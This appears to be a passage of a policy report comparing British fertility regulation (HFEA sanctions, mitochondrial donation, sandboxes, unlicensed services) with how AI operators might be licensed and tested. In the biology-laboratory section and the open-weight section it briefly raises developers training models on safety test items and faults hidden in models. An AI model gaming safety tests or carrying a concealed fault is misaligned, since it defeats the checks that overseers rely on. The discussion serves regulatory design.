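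Fines suit an NHS clinic less well. Homerton was short of staff, and a fine would have left the hospital with less money to hire more. The HFEA would have to pass the fine to the Treasury, so it could not spend the money on improving the clinic either. For a public hospital, it would make more sense to limit the number of patients until the hospital fills its vacancies.

The government has not yet changed the law. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, urged ministers to let the regulator fine clinics instead of closing them (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She noted that the government was still deciding how to proceed more than two years after the HFEA published its proposals, and she asked for a select committee and a draft bill.

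Lord Winston, a fertility doctor who was much less sympathetic to the regulator, told the Lords that inspectors had praised his laboratory one year and condemned it the next, although nothing they had praised had changed. He blamed the reversal on a different set of inspectors, some of whom worked in private practice and, he thought, were jealous. This is only his account, but it is relevant to the HFEA's request. If fines and partial suspensions become quick and common, more will depend on whether different inspectors would reach the same conclusion about a clinic.

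### Sanctions for an AI operator

No law gives an AI regulator these powers over operators in general, so the suggestions here are inferences from the fertility record. Small sanctions should be easier to design for AI than for a clinic, because a hospital can often change a setting to stop a scan-reading tool from handling children's scans and keep using it for adults. A clinic that stops freezing embryos has to change almost everything else it does.

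| Sanction | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing one use | The hospital stops using the tool on children's scans | The software may not separate the uses cleanly |
| Cutting access | The developer disables the operator's account | Has no effect on an open-weight model that the operator runs itself |
| Restricting a site | A biology laboratory may plan experiments with a model but must disconnect it from the robots | The company may move the work elsewhere |
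| Removing the responsible person | The hospital must appoint another doctor within 14 days, and a deputy takes over until then | The fault may lie with managers or the supplier |
| Fine | The operator pays several times what it saved by breaking the rule | Takes money from public services, or from customers if the operator raises its prices |

An AI regulator would need to be able to pause a single use immediately when it reasonably suspects serious harm, without having to show that the operator deserves to lose its whole licence. Otherwise, like the HFEA, it would have to choose between a narrow sanction that an appeal can delay and a broad one that takes effect at once.

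An immediate pause can also be a mistake, and a small company might not survive it. The law could make each pause lapse after, say, 30 days unless the regulator renewed it, and give the operator a hearing within the first ten days. A longer ban would need stronger evidence. The regulator should have to publish its reasons, leaving out any details that would help an attacker.

A regulator needs the developer's cooperation to cut off an operator's access, so the law should require the developer to obey an order to do so. Otherwise, the developer might refuse because the operator is a valuable customer. It might also go too far and cut off every hospital that uses the same product, since that would be simpler than finding one account, so the order should name the operator and the use.

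Removing the responsible person works best when that person caused the problem or concealed it. Replacing a doctor who had objected to an unsuitable tool would make matters worse, so an inspector would first need to find out who decided to use it.

### When a widely used deployment stops

A suspension could do more damage in AI than at Homerton, because one operator can serve very many people. Suppose a company uses a model to read chest X-rays for 40 hospitals, which together send it 6,000 a day. The model clears 60 per cent (3,600) without a radiologist looking, and radiologists read the other 2,400. Then the regulator finds that a recent update has made the model miss some cancers, and it suspends the licence.

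The radiologists now have 3,600 extra X-rays to read each day. If each radiologist reads 100 a day, the hospitals would need 36 more radiologists. If they can find only 20, 1,600 X-rays go unread every day, and after two weeks the backlog is 22,400. The hospitals should also recheck the X-rays that the model has cleared since the update. If the update was a month ago, there are about 108,000 of them.

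Whether suspension is the right response depends on how bad the fault is. If the update makes the model miss one extra cancer in every 10,000 X-rays it clears, it will miss about one more every three days. If the model is suspended and one in 500 of the X-rays left unread shows something urgent, about three patients a day will wait too long for help. These numbers are not directly comparable, because a missed cancer may stay hidden for months while a patient in the backlog may wait only days or weeks. But the regulator could plausibly harm more patients by switching the model off than by leaving it on while the company fixed it.

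The regulator could try a narrower measure first. If the old version of the model is sound and still available, the company could return to it the same day. If the fault affects only patients who have had lung surgery, radiologists could read those X-rays while the model continued with the rest. Both options depend on preparations the company must make in advance, so a licence should require a continuity plan.

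The Homerton suspension is a useful guide to what the plan should contain. The HFEA treated patients in the middle of a cycle differently from those who had not started. An AI operator could likewise finish work that would be dangerous to abandon and refuse new work. The hospital gave people near the age limit priority for transfers. The X-ray company's plan should similarly say which X-rays radiologists will read first. The doctors who requested the X-rays should set that order, because the model's judgement of urgency would be in doubt.

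Homerton's patients could also go elsewhere, because London has several other fertility clinics and their laboratories did not share Homerton's fault. AI operators often use the same few models, so a fault in one model may force rival companies to stop using it on the same day. The plan should therefore name a substitute that does not rely on the same model, which for some of the work will have to be people. The company should also have a contract that guarantees enough capacity.

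Those people need to stay in practice. If the 40 hospitals have used the tool for five years and stopped replacing retiring radiologists, they will not find 36 radiologists in a week, whatever their plan. The licence could require the hospitals to work without the tool one day every few months and report how far they fell behind. This would be expensive and unpopular, but it would show whether the plan was realistic.

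A suspended operator must also keep some of its duties. Under Ireland's *Health (Assisted Human Reproduction) Act 2024*, a clinic with a suspended licence may do only what the suspension order permits, but must still meet its obligations unless the order excuses it or makes them impossible. This is tidier than Britain's reliance on special directions. An AI law could similarly require the X-ray company to protect its logs and hand over patients' results in a format another provider can read. It should also require the company to set aside enough money for this work, because a suspended company may have no income.

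A consumer chatbot would be harder to plan for. Homerton knew who its patients were and could write to them, but a company with ten million chatbot users may not know which of them depend on it, for example to remember their medication. The regulator could begin by stopping new sign-ups, much as it stopped new referrals to Homerton, and let existing users export their records before the service closed. If the chatbot was giving dangerous medical advice, the company could block those answers straight away and direct users to a pharmacist or doctor.

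## How new techniques gain approval, and how long it takes

Parliament based the fertility law on the techniques of 1990, and clinics and researchers have since wanted to try new ones. They can get permission in four ways. The HFEA may decide that the existing law already covers the technique. It may authorise a new process for licensed clinics to use. It approves embryo tests for one inherited condition at a time. If the law forbids the technique, ministers have to ask Parliament to change the rules.

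| Route | Who decides | Test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the existing law | The HFEA, then the courts if someone objects | Whether the wording, read in the light of Parliament's purpose, covers the technique | Months, or more than three years if a case reaches the highest court |
| Authorising a new process | HFEA committees | Whether the process is safe and effective | No fixed period, followed by a two-year review |
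| Approving an embryo test | The HFEA's Statutory Approvals Committee | Whether the inherited condition is serious enough | The committee meets monthly |
| Making new regulations | Ministers and both Houses of Parliament | Whether a majority will vote for them | Seven years for mitochondrial donation |

### Old wording and new techniques

The 1990 Act defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete". In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep without fertilisation, by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. Bruno Quintavalle, of the campaign group ProLife Alliance, argued in court that a human embryo made this way would fall outside the Act, so the HFEA could not license it. The High Court agreed in November 2001. That left human cloning unregulated, and Parliament banned reproductive cloning within three weeks.

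The government won on appeal, and in 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed that the Act covered cloned embryos. Lord Bingham reasoned that Parliament had meant to regulate all live human embryos outside the body, and had mentioned fertilisation only because it knew of no other way to make one. By analogy, he said a court could not apply an old law about dogs to cats, but could apply it to an animal that people only later came to regard as a dog.

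The second case concerned Zain Hashmi, a boy with a serious inherited blood disorder. The HFEA had allowed a clinic to test his parents' embryos for the disorder and for a tissue match, so that cord blood from a new baby could treat him. The Act permitted tests of whether an embryo was "suitable" to place in a woman. Josephine Quintavalle, of the group Comment on Reproductive Ethics, argued that a suitable embryo meant a healthy one. In 2005 the Lords decided unanimously that "suitable" could mean suitable for the particular mother, which left the HFEA to judge which reasons for testing were acceptable. In 2008 Parliament narrowed this discretion by listing five permitted purposes of embryo testing in the Act, including tissue matching.

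The Act was also broad enough to cover genome editing in research. Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, wanted to use CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to learn which genes a human embryo needs in its first days. The HFEA could license this without a new law, because the Act sets conditions on the purpose of embryo research and the need for embryos, but few on the tools. *The regulation of scientific developments*, a 2022 HFEA discussion paper, says nobody outside China had done such work before. It dates the licence to 2015, although the HFEA announced its decision in February 2016. Parliament had helped in 2008 by removing a general ban on altering an embryo's genes in research, while keeping the ban on placing an edited embryo in a woman.

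An AI law could copy this approach by naming the work instead of the technology. A licence for "planning biological experiments" would still apply if a new kind of AI replaced today's language models, whereas a law about "large language models" might cover the new kind only if a court read it broadly, as Lord Bingham did with the definition of an embryo. The drawback is that people cannot be sure what broad words cover until a court decides, which took more than three years in the Hashmi family's case.

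### New processes and new conditions

For a new treatment process, such as a different way of preparing eggs, one HFEA committee assesses the science and another makes the formal decision. If they find the process safe and effective, the HFEA adds it to a list of processes that any clinic licensed for that kind of work may use. The HFEA then reviews it for two years. Clinics that use it must say so and send in their data at the end, and the HFEA can remove it from the list if the results are bad.

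The review is weaker than it sounds because the Act does not let the HFEA set standards for the data, so clinics can send in poor evidence. The HFEA sometimes responds by extending the two-year period, and clinics keep using the process while the regulator knows little about the results. The HFEA also has no formal option between authorising and refusing a process, and cannot require clinics to offer it only as part of a research study. According to the discussion paper, this may set too high a bar for initial approval and stifle useful ideas.

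Software that grades embryos from photographs does not fit this route well. The HFEA describes the legal test as whether a process makes cells ineffective or harms the person who receives them, and admits that this is ambiguous for processes that do not affect the cells but might affect the patient. Grading software does not touch the embryos, but it may influence which one a doctor transfers. The discussion paper found few high-quality studies of AI in fertility treatment, and says that probably few regulators understand AI well enough to know when to use their powers.

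Approval for embryo testing is narrower, because a clinic may test only for conditions that the Statutory Approvals Committee considers serious. An embryologist removes a few cells from an embryo, and a laboratory checks them for a fault in a single gene. The committee is considering increasingly rare conditions, according to the HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 11 March 2026* (2026). Some are so new that they have no number in OMIM, the standard catalogue of genetic disorders, and the committee has to ask research bodies for advice.

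Approvals can also go out of date as medicine improves. A condition that killed children when the committee approved it may now respond to treatment, and HFEA papers (2026) record a review of the whole list for this reason. An AI regulator would need similar reviews. If a shortage of radiologists ends, for example, it should reconsider any tool it approved because of that shortage.

The requirement to name a serious condition also rules out some tests. Companies in the United States offer polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genes to estimate an embryo's chance of developing a condition such as type 2 diabetes, or its likely intelligence. The second part of the HFEA's discussion paper, *The regulation of scientific developments*, says these tests do not meet the Act's requirements. It notes that the scores work less well for people without European ancestry, because most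 of the underlying studies were of Europeans. If Parliament ever allowed such tests, the HFEA would expect to approve them one condition at a time.

### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have a little DNA of their own. Children inherit it from their mothers, and faults in it can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In pronuclear transfer, the clinic fertilises one of the mother's eggs and one from a donor. Before the DNA from the egg and sperm has combined in either one, an embryologist removes both sets from the donor's egg and replaces them with the two sets from the mother's egg. The child gets nearly all its genes from its parents but its mitochondria mostly from the donor.

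In 2008, Parliament allowed ministers to make an exception to the ban on altered embryos in order to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, though no technique for doing so was ready for patients. Both Houses would have to approve the details.

The HFEA convened an expert panel, which reviewed the science in 2011, 2013 and 2014. Each time the panel found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe but asked for more experiments. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that studies ethics in medicine and biology, published a favourable report in 2012. The HFEA held a public consultation later that year and reported broad support to the government in 2013. The health department consulted on draft regulations in 2014. Parliament approved them in February 2015, by 382 votes to 128 in the Commons and 280 to 48 in the Lords, and they came into force that October.

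Clinics still needed regulatory approval after the vote. The HFEA waited for a fourth scientific review, and in December 2016 approved what BioNews calls "cautious clinical use". In *Mitochondrial donation approved for clinical practice*, the president of the Academy of Medical Sciences said the review panel had found the techniques "sufficiently safe" for certain patients. Newcastle Fertility Centre received the first licence in March 2017, but still needed permission for each patient from the Statutory Approvals Committee, which approved the first two women in early 2018.

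By 10 May 2023 the committee had approved 32 patients, according to the HFEA's *Mitochondrial donation treatment*. That month the HFEA confirmed the first British births from the treatment, without giving an exact number. By 1 July 2025 the number of approved patients had risen only to 35.

That July the Newcastle team reported eight births. Newcastle Hospitals says 8 of 22 patients who had pronuclear transfer became pregnant. Seven of them had given birth, one to twins, and the other was still pregnant. The HFEA counts 25 patients who had the treatment, so the success rate depends partly on which patients are included. All eight children were healthy at birth and developing normally, according to BioNews' *Healthy children born after mitochondrial donation in the UK*. Three later had health problems. Doctors treated these successfully and did not think the technique had caused them.

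Eight children are too few to rule out even a fairly common side effect. If the technique harmed one child in ten, there would still be about a 43 per cent chance (0.9^8) that none of the first eight would show it. The Act does not require clinics to follow children up over the long term, although the HFEA's register could help with this.

Each permission covered a different question. Parliament decided that the purpose was acceptable and named the techniques. In licensing Newcastle, the HFEA considered whether that clinic could carry them out. The Statutory Approvals Committee considered whether each woman needed the treatment, because the clinic may offer it only to women whom ordinary embryo testing is unlikely to help. Most families in the Newcastle programme did not need it. Of 39 patients who had embryo testing instead, 16 became pregnant, and they had 18 babies.

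It took about 15 years to get from the enabling power to the first confirmed births. Parliament was responsible for only seven of those years, and some of that time went on experiments that any careful doctor would have wanted. Teams abroad moved faster. BioNews reports births in Mexico, Ukraine and Greece before the first in Britain, and the Mexican birth, in 2016, came before Newcastle had a licence. Some British families may have missed the chance of a healthy child because of the delay. In return, the British programme has treated a defined group of patients and published its failures as well as its successes.

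Regulators could require the same three permissions for AI deployments, but only for the most dangerous uses. Approving each patient individually was practical because there were only 35 patients in seven years, while a busy X-ray service handles more cases than that in a day.

### Where the wording no longer fits

The mitochondrial regulations name two techniques, pronuclear transfer and a similar one that moves the mother's DNA before fertilisation. Scientists have also worked on a third, polar body transfer, which uses small cells that an egg produces as it matures. The HFEA points out that clinics could not use it even if it worked better, because the regulations do not mention it. Parliament could instead have set the aim of avoiding passing on serious mitochondrial disease and let the HFEA judge the methods.

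Stem cells cause a more basic problem because researchers can grow them into structures that resemble early embryos, without using an egg or sperm. Cave (2024), in *How can we regulate embryo model research without stifling it?*, says most people accept that these embryo models do not meet the legal definition of an embryo. They therefore need no HFEA licence, and the 14-day limit does not apply. In 2024 a Cambridge research network and the Progress Educational Trust, the charity that publishes BioNews, issued a voluntary code with an oversight committee to review projects. Cave, who chaired a Nuffield Council working group on the subject, likes the flexibility of such codes but notes that nobody has to obey them.

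The Nuffield Council on Bioethics sees a danger that a court might follow Lord Bingham's approach and decide that a sufficiently realistic embryo model is an embryo. It says a similar interpretation effectively halted research on embryo models in Australia. The Council wants Parliament to state that models and embryos are legally distinct, and to ban anyone from placing a model in a woman or an animal. It also wants a trial scheme in which a regulator could develop suitable rules. But the people behind the voluntary code said their immediate priority was to get the code's own oversight working, according to BioNews' *Governance and law reform proposals for stem cell based embryo models*.

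Better models could also make it harder to license research on real embryos, because researchers have to show that no alternative would work. If a model could answer most of the same questions, the HFEA might struggle to call a real embryo "necessary", even where scientists wanted one to check the model's results.

The Act bans the use of eggs and sperm grown from stem cells in treatment, because it requires eggs to come from ovaries and sperm from testes, but it does not otherwise regulate them. In a June 2022 discussion paper, the HFEA said they might never allow same-sex couples to have children genetically related to both partners. The following year researchers announced the birth of mice with two biological fathers. According to the Nuffield Council, some scientists now think usable human eggs and sperm could be about seven years away. If approval takes as long as it did for mitochondrial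 donation, Parliament would need to start now to be ready by then.

### The 14-day limit

When the 14-day limit became law, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for that long. The limit barely restricted research at the time, which probably made it easier to agree on. Researchers can now keep embryos alive for nearly 14 days, and then destroy them because the law requires it. Many want to study the two weeks after the limit, when the heart and nervous system begin to form and some causes of miscarriage may arise.

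The HFEA's 2022 discussion paper considered keeping the embryo research limit, replacing it immediately, or giving Parliament a quicker way to change it later. It warned that deciding each project's limit separately would be slow and contentious, and said the present rule has the advantage of being clear. In 2023 the HFEA asked for the quicker procedure without proposing a new limit. Its chief executive recommended 28 days at a conference in 2024, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

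The Nuffield Council recommended a 30-day limit in December 2026, after a review that included a citizens' summit of about 110 people. In June it had said it did not aim to advocate any particular outcome. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* collects responses from researchers. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Crick, welcomed the longer limit, provided that review was strict. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, objected that the public had relied on promises of medical benefits made by the scientists who stood to gain most from the change. She recalled that scientists had made similar promises about embryonic stem cells, and those now look exaggerated.

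Smajdor also wondered whether the old rule was ever a moral limit, or only a way to reassure people that some things were forbidden. Limits on AI could be dropped in the same way. Legislators can easily ban something that no model can do, but the vote becomes harder once a company can build such a model and list diseases it might cure.

### Three years without a bill

The HFEA began publicly discussing specific reforms in 2020, three years before it published its proposals. On science, it asked for more discretion to approve new techniques and for a law that ministers could update through regulations, with Parliament's approval. It argued that changing some rules currently requires reopening the whole Act, which has happened once in more than 30 years.

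The Lords debated the proposals on 4 June 2026. Baroness Deech said that even a limited reform, such as a power to extend the 14-day limit by regulations, was urgent. The Bishop of Chelmsford, who has three children after fertility treatment, supported stronger safety powers but wanted to keep the limit. Lord Winston thought the larger mistake was having a special regulator for one small area of medicine.

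Baroness Blake of Leeds, replying for the government, agreed that the Act needed updating. But according to Parallel Parliament, she said the legislative programme was full and the government could not reform the Act in the current parliamentary session. She said ministers would consider the options, including a select committee. Deech replied that the last reform had begun with such a committee and a draft bill, and that if the government did not start now "we will never get around to it".

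Everyone in the debate accepted that the law was old, but the reform most speakers wanted still had to compete for parliamentary time with the rest of the government's plans. An AI law that relied on new Acts to stay current would have the same problem, and would need updating more often.

### How quickly AI changes

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzles and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). It scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. This improvement took eight months, a third of the HFEA's review period for a single new process.

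The comparison is a little unfair to the HFEA, because a model can score higher on a test without being put to a new use. A hospital that uses AI only to transcribe notes still has the same use for it after a new version arrives. But approving every version separately would not work. If a developer released a version every three months and approval took three months, each version would be out of date on the day its users could switch to it, and they would have spent those months without its security fixes.

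### Which changes the biology laboratory should report

The hypothetical laboratory described earlier, where a frontier model plans experiments for robots, would face such changes all the time. Its licence already lets it switch to a new version of the model that passes a fixed set of tests, once it has told the regulator. The same approach can cover other changes. The regulator should care more about whether a change affects what the laboratory can do, or who checks the work, than about whether the software is new.

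| Change | What the licence requires | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New version that passes the tests | Notice | The permitted work stays the same |
| New version that fails any part of them | Fresh approval | Its safeguards or its plans may be worse |
| Return to an approved version after a fault | Notice within a day of switching | Waiting would keep the faulty version running |
| New template for laying out plans | Neither, but the laboratory logs it | Staff still read and approve the same information |
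| Faster robot that does the same tasks | Neither, but the laboratory logs it | The model can do nothing new |
| Tool that searches published papers | Notice | The model gets more information, but no new physical ability |
| Tool that orders DNA from a supplier | Fresh approval | The model could obtain materials that staff did not choose |
| Model from another developer | Fresh approval | The safeguards and the contract for records are different |
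| Looser safeguards for biology questions | Fresh approval | The licence requires the developer's safeguards |

The laboratory's tests include only 40 disguised requests for forbidden work, which is too few. A model that helped with one in 20 such requests would still have about a 13 per cent chance of refusing all 40 (0.95^40), but a negligible chance of refusing 200. The regulator should also keep some of the requests secret and replace them regularly, because developers may otherwise train their models on them.

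A developer can also change its filters without giving the model a new name, and the laboratory might not notice. The contract should require the developer to announce such changes, and the laboratory could rerun the tests every week in case the developer forgets. If the results suddenly get worse, the laboratory should stop using the model until it knows why.

A large improvement can also be a problem. Suppose a new version passes every test and also designs experiments that the old one could not. The biologist who approves its plans may no longer understand them well enough to spot a dangerous one, which would make approval a much weaker safeguard. The laboratory could keep a set of 50 problems that the old version failed. If the new one solves more than ten, say, the laboratory would give the regulator 30 days' notice before switching, so that the regulator has time to ask whether staff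 can still follow the plans. The numbers are arbitrary, but a jump like the one on ARC-AGI-3 would easily exceed the threshold.

### Pilots and sandboxes

The HFEA would like an option between approving a technique for everyone and refusing it. One model is the regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets a few firms try something new on real customers, under close supervision and for a limited time. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, runs one for new financial products, and the Information Commissioner's Office runs another for uses of personal data.

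The HFEA proposes a sandbox in which it would confine a technique to certain clinics for a fixed period and tell them what data to collect. At the end it could release the technique to all clinics, extend the trial or stop it. Patients would have to know that the treatment was experimental. The HFEA would not use a sandbox where the safety risks were unacceptable, and a sandbox could not permit anything that the Act forbids. A sandbox would therefore not have helped with mitochondrial donation before 2015, and it would not help with the 14-day limit now.

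Mitochondrial donation has since worked like a pilot, with one clinic, selected patients and published results. The HFEA could limit it this way using its ordinary licensing powers because Parliament had written tight conditions for that treatment. It has no such control over most new processes, which any suitable clinic can adopt once they are on the list. Unproven treatment add-ons are the best-known result of weak control over what clinics offer.

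A pilot could test whether the biology laboratory's model can safely run robots overnight with nobody approving the plans. The regulator could let five laboratories try it for 100 nights each, using only harmless yeast and a fixed stock of materials. If nothing serious went wrong in those 500 nights, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent a night, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For a laboratory that ran 300 nights a year, that would mean almost two serious failures annually. That rate may be acceptable with yeast but would not be with a pathogen, and no pilot of a reasonable size could show that the rate was low enough for pathogen work.

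Pilots also take a lot of staff time. The HFEA notes that the financial regulator checks each sandbox applicant before accepting it and evaluates it again at the end. The HFEA would have to do the same for fertility clinics, and expects that an easier route would attract more applications. An AI regulator could limit this work by running joint pilots for laboratories that want to try the same thing, and by reserving pilots for new kinds of autonomy or new tools, since the ordinary tests can deal with most new versions.

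Some sandboxes protect participants from certain penalties if they report problems immediately. This is sensible for faults that nobody could have foreseen, because the regulator mainly wants to learn about them. The protection should not cover a laboratory that turned off its logs or used materials outside the agreed list.

When the data in one of the HFEA's two-year reviews are poor, both the review and the treatment continue, which gives clinics little reason to collect better data. To avoid this problem, an AI pilot should stop on its closing date unless the regulator has seen enough evidence to renew it. Laboratories that wanted to keep their robots running at night would then have to supply that evidence.

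## Services and suppliers that a licence does not reach

Pilots, tests and notice periods apply only to organisations that need a licence. Much of the business that has grown up around fertility clinics since 1990 does not need one. Patients can therefore spend thousands of pounds on fertility services that the HFEA has no power to inspect.

### A clinic with no premises

Apricity Fertility launched in London in 2018 and called itself Britain's top virtual fertility clinic. It held consultations online and guided patients through treatment with an app, while licensed partner clinics collected the eggs and transferred the embryos. On 20 December 2024 it told customers by email that it would stop all operations on 1 January, according to BioNews' *Virtual IVF clinic Apricity Fertility ceases operations with little warning*. A planned investment had fallen through. The company promised patients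 that they could finish their treatment at a partner clinic or have their money back.

The BBC's *Warning over IVF concierge clinics* reports that Apricity owed 52 patients £119,000, and that its liquidator told them they were unlikely to be paid. The average debt was about £2,300, but one patient, Syreeta Sandhu, lost nearly £15,000. Apricity had matched her with an egg donor and hired a licensed clinic, King's Fertility, to treat her. When she contacted King's, it told her that Apricity had not paid it and that data protection rules prevented the clinic from seeing her file or her donor's details.

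The HFEA said the law allowed it to regulate only licensed clinics, meaning the premises where treatment takes place, and that it could not help anyone get a refund. In the Lords, the health minister Baroness Merron advised patients to check their consumer rights and contact trading standards, the local officials who enforce consumer law. In the same exchange, Lord Winston said Apricity had advertised a success rate more than double the national one, which he called impossible (Hansard, *Apricity Fertility closure*, 2025).

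Apricity was partly regulated. It registered with the Care Quality Commission (CQC) in 2019, and inspectors rated it "Good" in 2022, including for leadership. The CQC's *Apricity Fertility* (2022) lists findings on staff skills, safety alerts and complaints, but none on whether the company could afford to finish the treatment it had sold. An HFEA licence might not have prevented the collapse either, since the HFEA does not check clinics' finances. But a licensed clinic that closes must support its patients and keep their eggs, sperm and embryos safe. Patients may not realise which companies have these duties. The HFEA has found unlicensed virtual clinics that list an "HFEA regulatory fee" in their prices.

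The AI counterpart is a company that sells someone else's model under its own brand. It might offer village surgeries an online X-ray department, take the bookings and payments, and send the images to a licensed company, which uses its model to read them. If the reseller went bankrupt, the licensed company could be left with thousands of images labelled only by code number and no way to tell a patient about a suspected tumour. The licence should therefore require the licensed company to have its own way to contact patients and to finish any case it has accepted.

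Apricity worked online and could not collect eggs, so a licensed clinic always did the most hazardous work. But an AI reseller can itself change the hazardous part of the service, for example by rewriting the model's instructions or removing the step where a doctor checks the answer. A reseller that does this is running the model for its own purpose, so it is an operator and should need its own licence.

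### Extras inside a licensed clinic

Licensed clinics also sell treatment add-ons, which the HFEA cannot control. These are optional extras claimed to improve the chance of a baby, usually on weak evidence. BioNews' *Fertility regulator survey reveals widespread use of IVF add-ons* reports that 73 per cent of the 1,500 patients in the HFEA's 2024 survey had used an additional test, treatment or emerging technology. That figure can include vitamins and acupuncture, so it sounds worse than it is, but some add-ons cost thousands of pounds. The BBC's *Fertility patients sold unproven add-ons, HFEA says* reports that most patients who used an add-on did so because the clinic recommended it, and that only about a third said anyone had explained the possible risks.

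The HFEA rates the evidence for each add-on and expects clinics to show patients the rating, the cost and the likely benefit, but it cannot stop a clinic from selling a badly rated add-on. It also lacks good information on which clinics sell which add-ons, because clinics do not have to report them to it, as Baroness Deech told the Lords in June 2026.

One argument for rating treatments rather than banning them is that the evidence can change. In 2019 the HFEA's scientific advisers gave their worst rating, red, to PGT-A, a test that checks whether an embryo has the right number of chromosomes. By July 2023 they had rated it green for reducing the chance of miscarriage in most patients, according to BioNews' *PGT-P in the UK*. A ban in 2019 might have kept a useful test from some of those patients. But the green rating covers only miscarriage, and a clinic selling the test has little reason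 to mention this.

A licensed AI service could gain extras in the same way. Suppose the supplier of a hospital's scan-reading tool adds a panel that estimates each patient's chance of dying within a year. The hospital has permission to use the tool to look for cancer, and nobody has tested whether the new estimate is accurate. A doctor might still look at it before deciding how aggressively to treat a patient.

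A couple has to choose and pay for an add-on, while a software update can give every hospital a new free feature overnight. However, the hospital can turn a feature off and check its logs to see who has used it. An AI licence could require suppliers to leave new features off until the hospital has permission to use them. The regulator could exempt minor features, such as one that sorts the day's appointments, and use ratings for features that might waste money but are unlikely to hurt anyone.

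### Sperm donors on the internet

In the early 2000s a business could sell fresh sperm online without a licence. A minister said in 2003 that the 1990 Act did not generally cover services that supplied sperm without providing treatment (Hansard, *Human sperm donor services*). Regulations closed this gap in July 2007 by making it a crime to procure or distribute sperm without a licence (Walsh, 2010, *Crackdown on internet sperm providers*).

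Three years later a jury convicted Ricky Gage and Nigel Woodforth, whose website had arranged 792 deliveries of sperm and made about £250,000. According to Family Law, they argued that they ran only an introduction service and that users made their own private agreements. BioNews' *Men convicted over illegal sperm website* reports that the authorities learned of the business after a customer failed to become pregnant and complained. She might never have complained if she had conceived.

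The new law defined procurement broadly, as any process that makes sperm available. But the HFEA took legal advice and concluded that a website procures sperm only if the recipient physically gets it as a direct result. *Sperm sourced via the internet* (2011), a letter from the HFEA's chair to clinics, explained that arranging a delivery would count as procurement, though merely introducing a donor to a recipient apparently would not. The argument that failed for Gage and Woodforth might therefore work for a website that really only introduced people.

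Sperm donors now advertise through apps and social media. A woman who uses such a donor commits no offence, but a donor who freezes his sperm or arranges its delivery does, and the HFEA refers such cases to the police. Licensed clinics may use each donor's sperm for no more than ten families in Britain. The HFEA's *FAQs relating to unregulated sperm donation* links serial private donors to more than 200 British children, who may not know that they have half-siblings nearby. In 2023 the HFEA wrote that it was "difficult to see how any regulatory regime could effectively tackle such arrangements".

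Some women use private donors because a clinic costs too much. Single women and female couples get the least NHS funding for fertility treatment, and the HFEA says it does not blame anyone who feels they have no other choice. Many would presumably prefer a clinic if they could afford one, because clinics screen donors for disease and ensure that the donor will not be the child's legal parent. Cheaper treatment would probably bring more of these women to clinics than prosecutions would.

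An open-weight model on a home computer is similarly private. But the police can arrest a donor, and he can supply only a limited number of women, whereas anyone can copy a model file any number of times. Another difference is that someone who wants a model to write malware has no reason to prefer a licensed service, however cheap it is.

Companies that run open-weight models are much easier to regulate. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring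 them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

Congress can tell an American contractor which software to use, even though it cannot make a Chinese company withdraw a file that people have already downloaded. An activity licence would similarly apply to the user, so a hospital would need permission to diagnose patients with a Chinese open-weight model, just as it would with a rented American one. The open-weight model might be easier to inspect in one respect, because the hospital can keep the same version for years and store all the logs itself. But the hospital would have no developer to call if something went wrong, and testing might not reveal a fault that someone had hidden in the model.

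### Embryo data sent abroad

In December 2025 the Guardian reported that couples having IVF in Britain were ranking their embryos by predicted IQ, height and health (Devlin (2025), in *IVF couples in Britain use legal loophole to get IQ predictions*). British clinics are not allowed to offer these polygenic scores, but they can offer PGT-A, and newer versions of this test often sequence the embryo's whole genome. A couple can ask the laboratory for the raw data, send it to an American company for scoring and tell their clinic which embryo they would like.

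Herasight, one such company, charges $50,000 to assess any number of embryos and confirmed it had worked with patients of British clinics, according to Femtech World's *UK couples exploiting legal loophole to rank embryos*. Two patients at Avenues, a London clinic, told staff they had sent their data to an American company. The clinic took no part in the analysis and could not advise them on the results, but it was still responsible for their treatment (BioNews' *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK*).

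In early 2026 the HFEA's chief executive, Thompson, restated its position that polygenic testing is unlawful and argued that sending the data abroad makes no difference (*PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence*). Licence condition T88 forbids a clinic from transferring an embryo after a genetic test that the HFEA has not authorised, so a doctor who acts on a preference based on polygenic scores breaks the law. Thompson also denied that couples have an automatic right to the raw data, reasoning that data which cannot lawfully affect treatment is not the patient's personal data. In May 2026 the HFEA's board agreed to publish a clear statement of this position (HFEA, *Authority meeting*, 2026).

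The point about data is open to dispute. According to the commentary from Avenues, the laboratory would have broken the law by refusing the two patients' request. But as a reply to Thompson in BioNews notes, neither the courts nor the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, has settled the question. It matters because the HFEA has no practical way to stop a couple from sending the file abroad once they have it.

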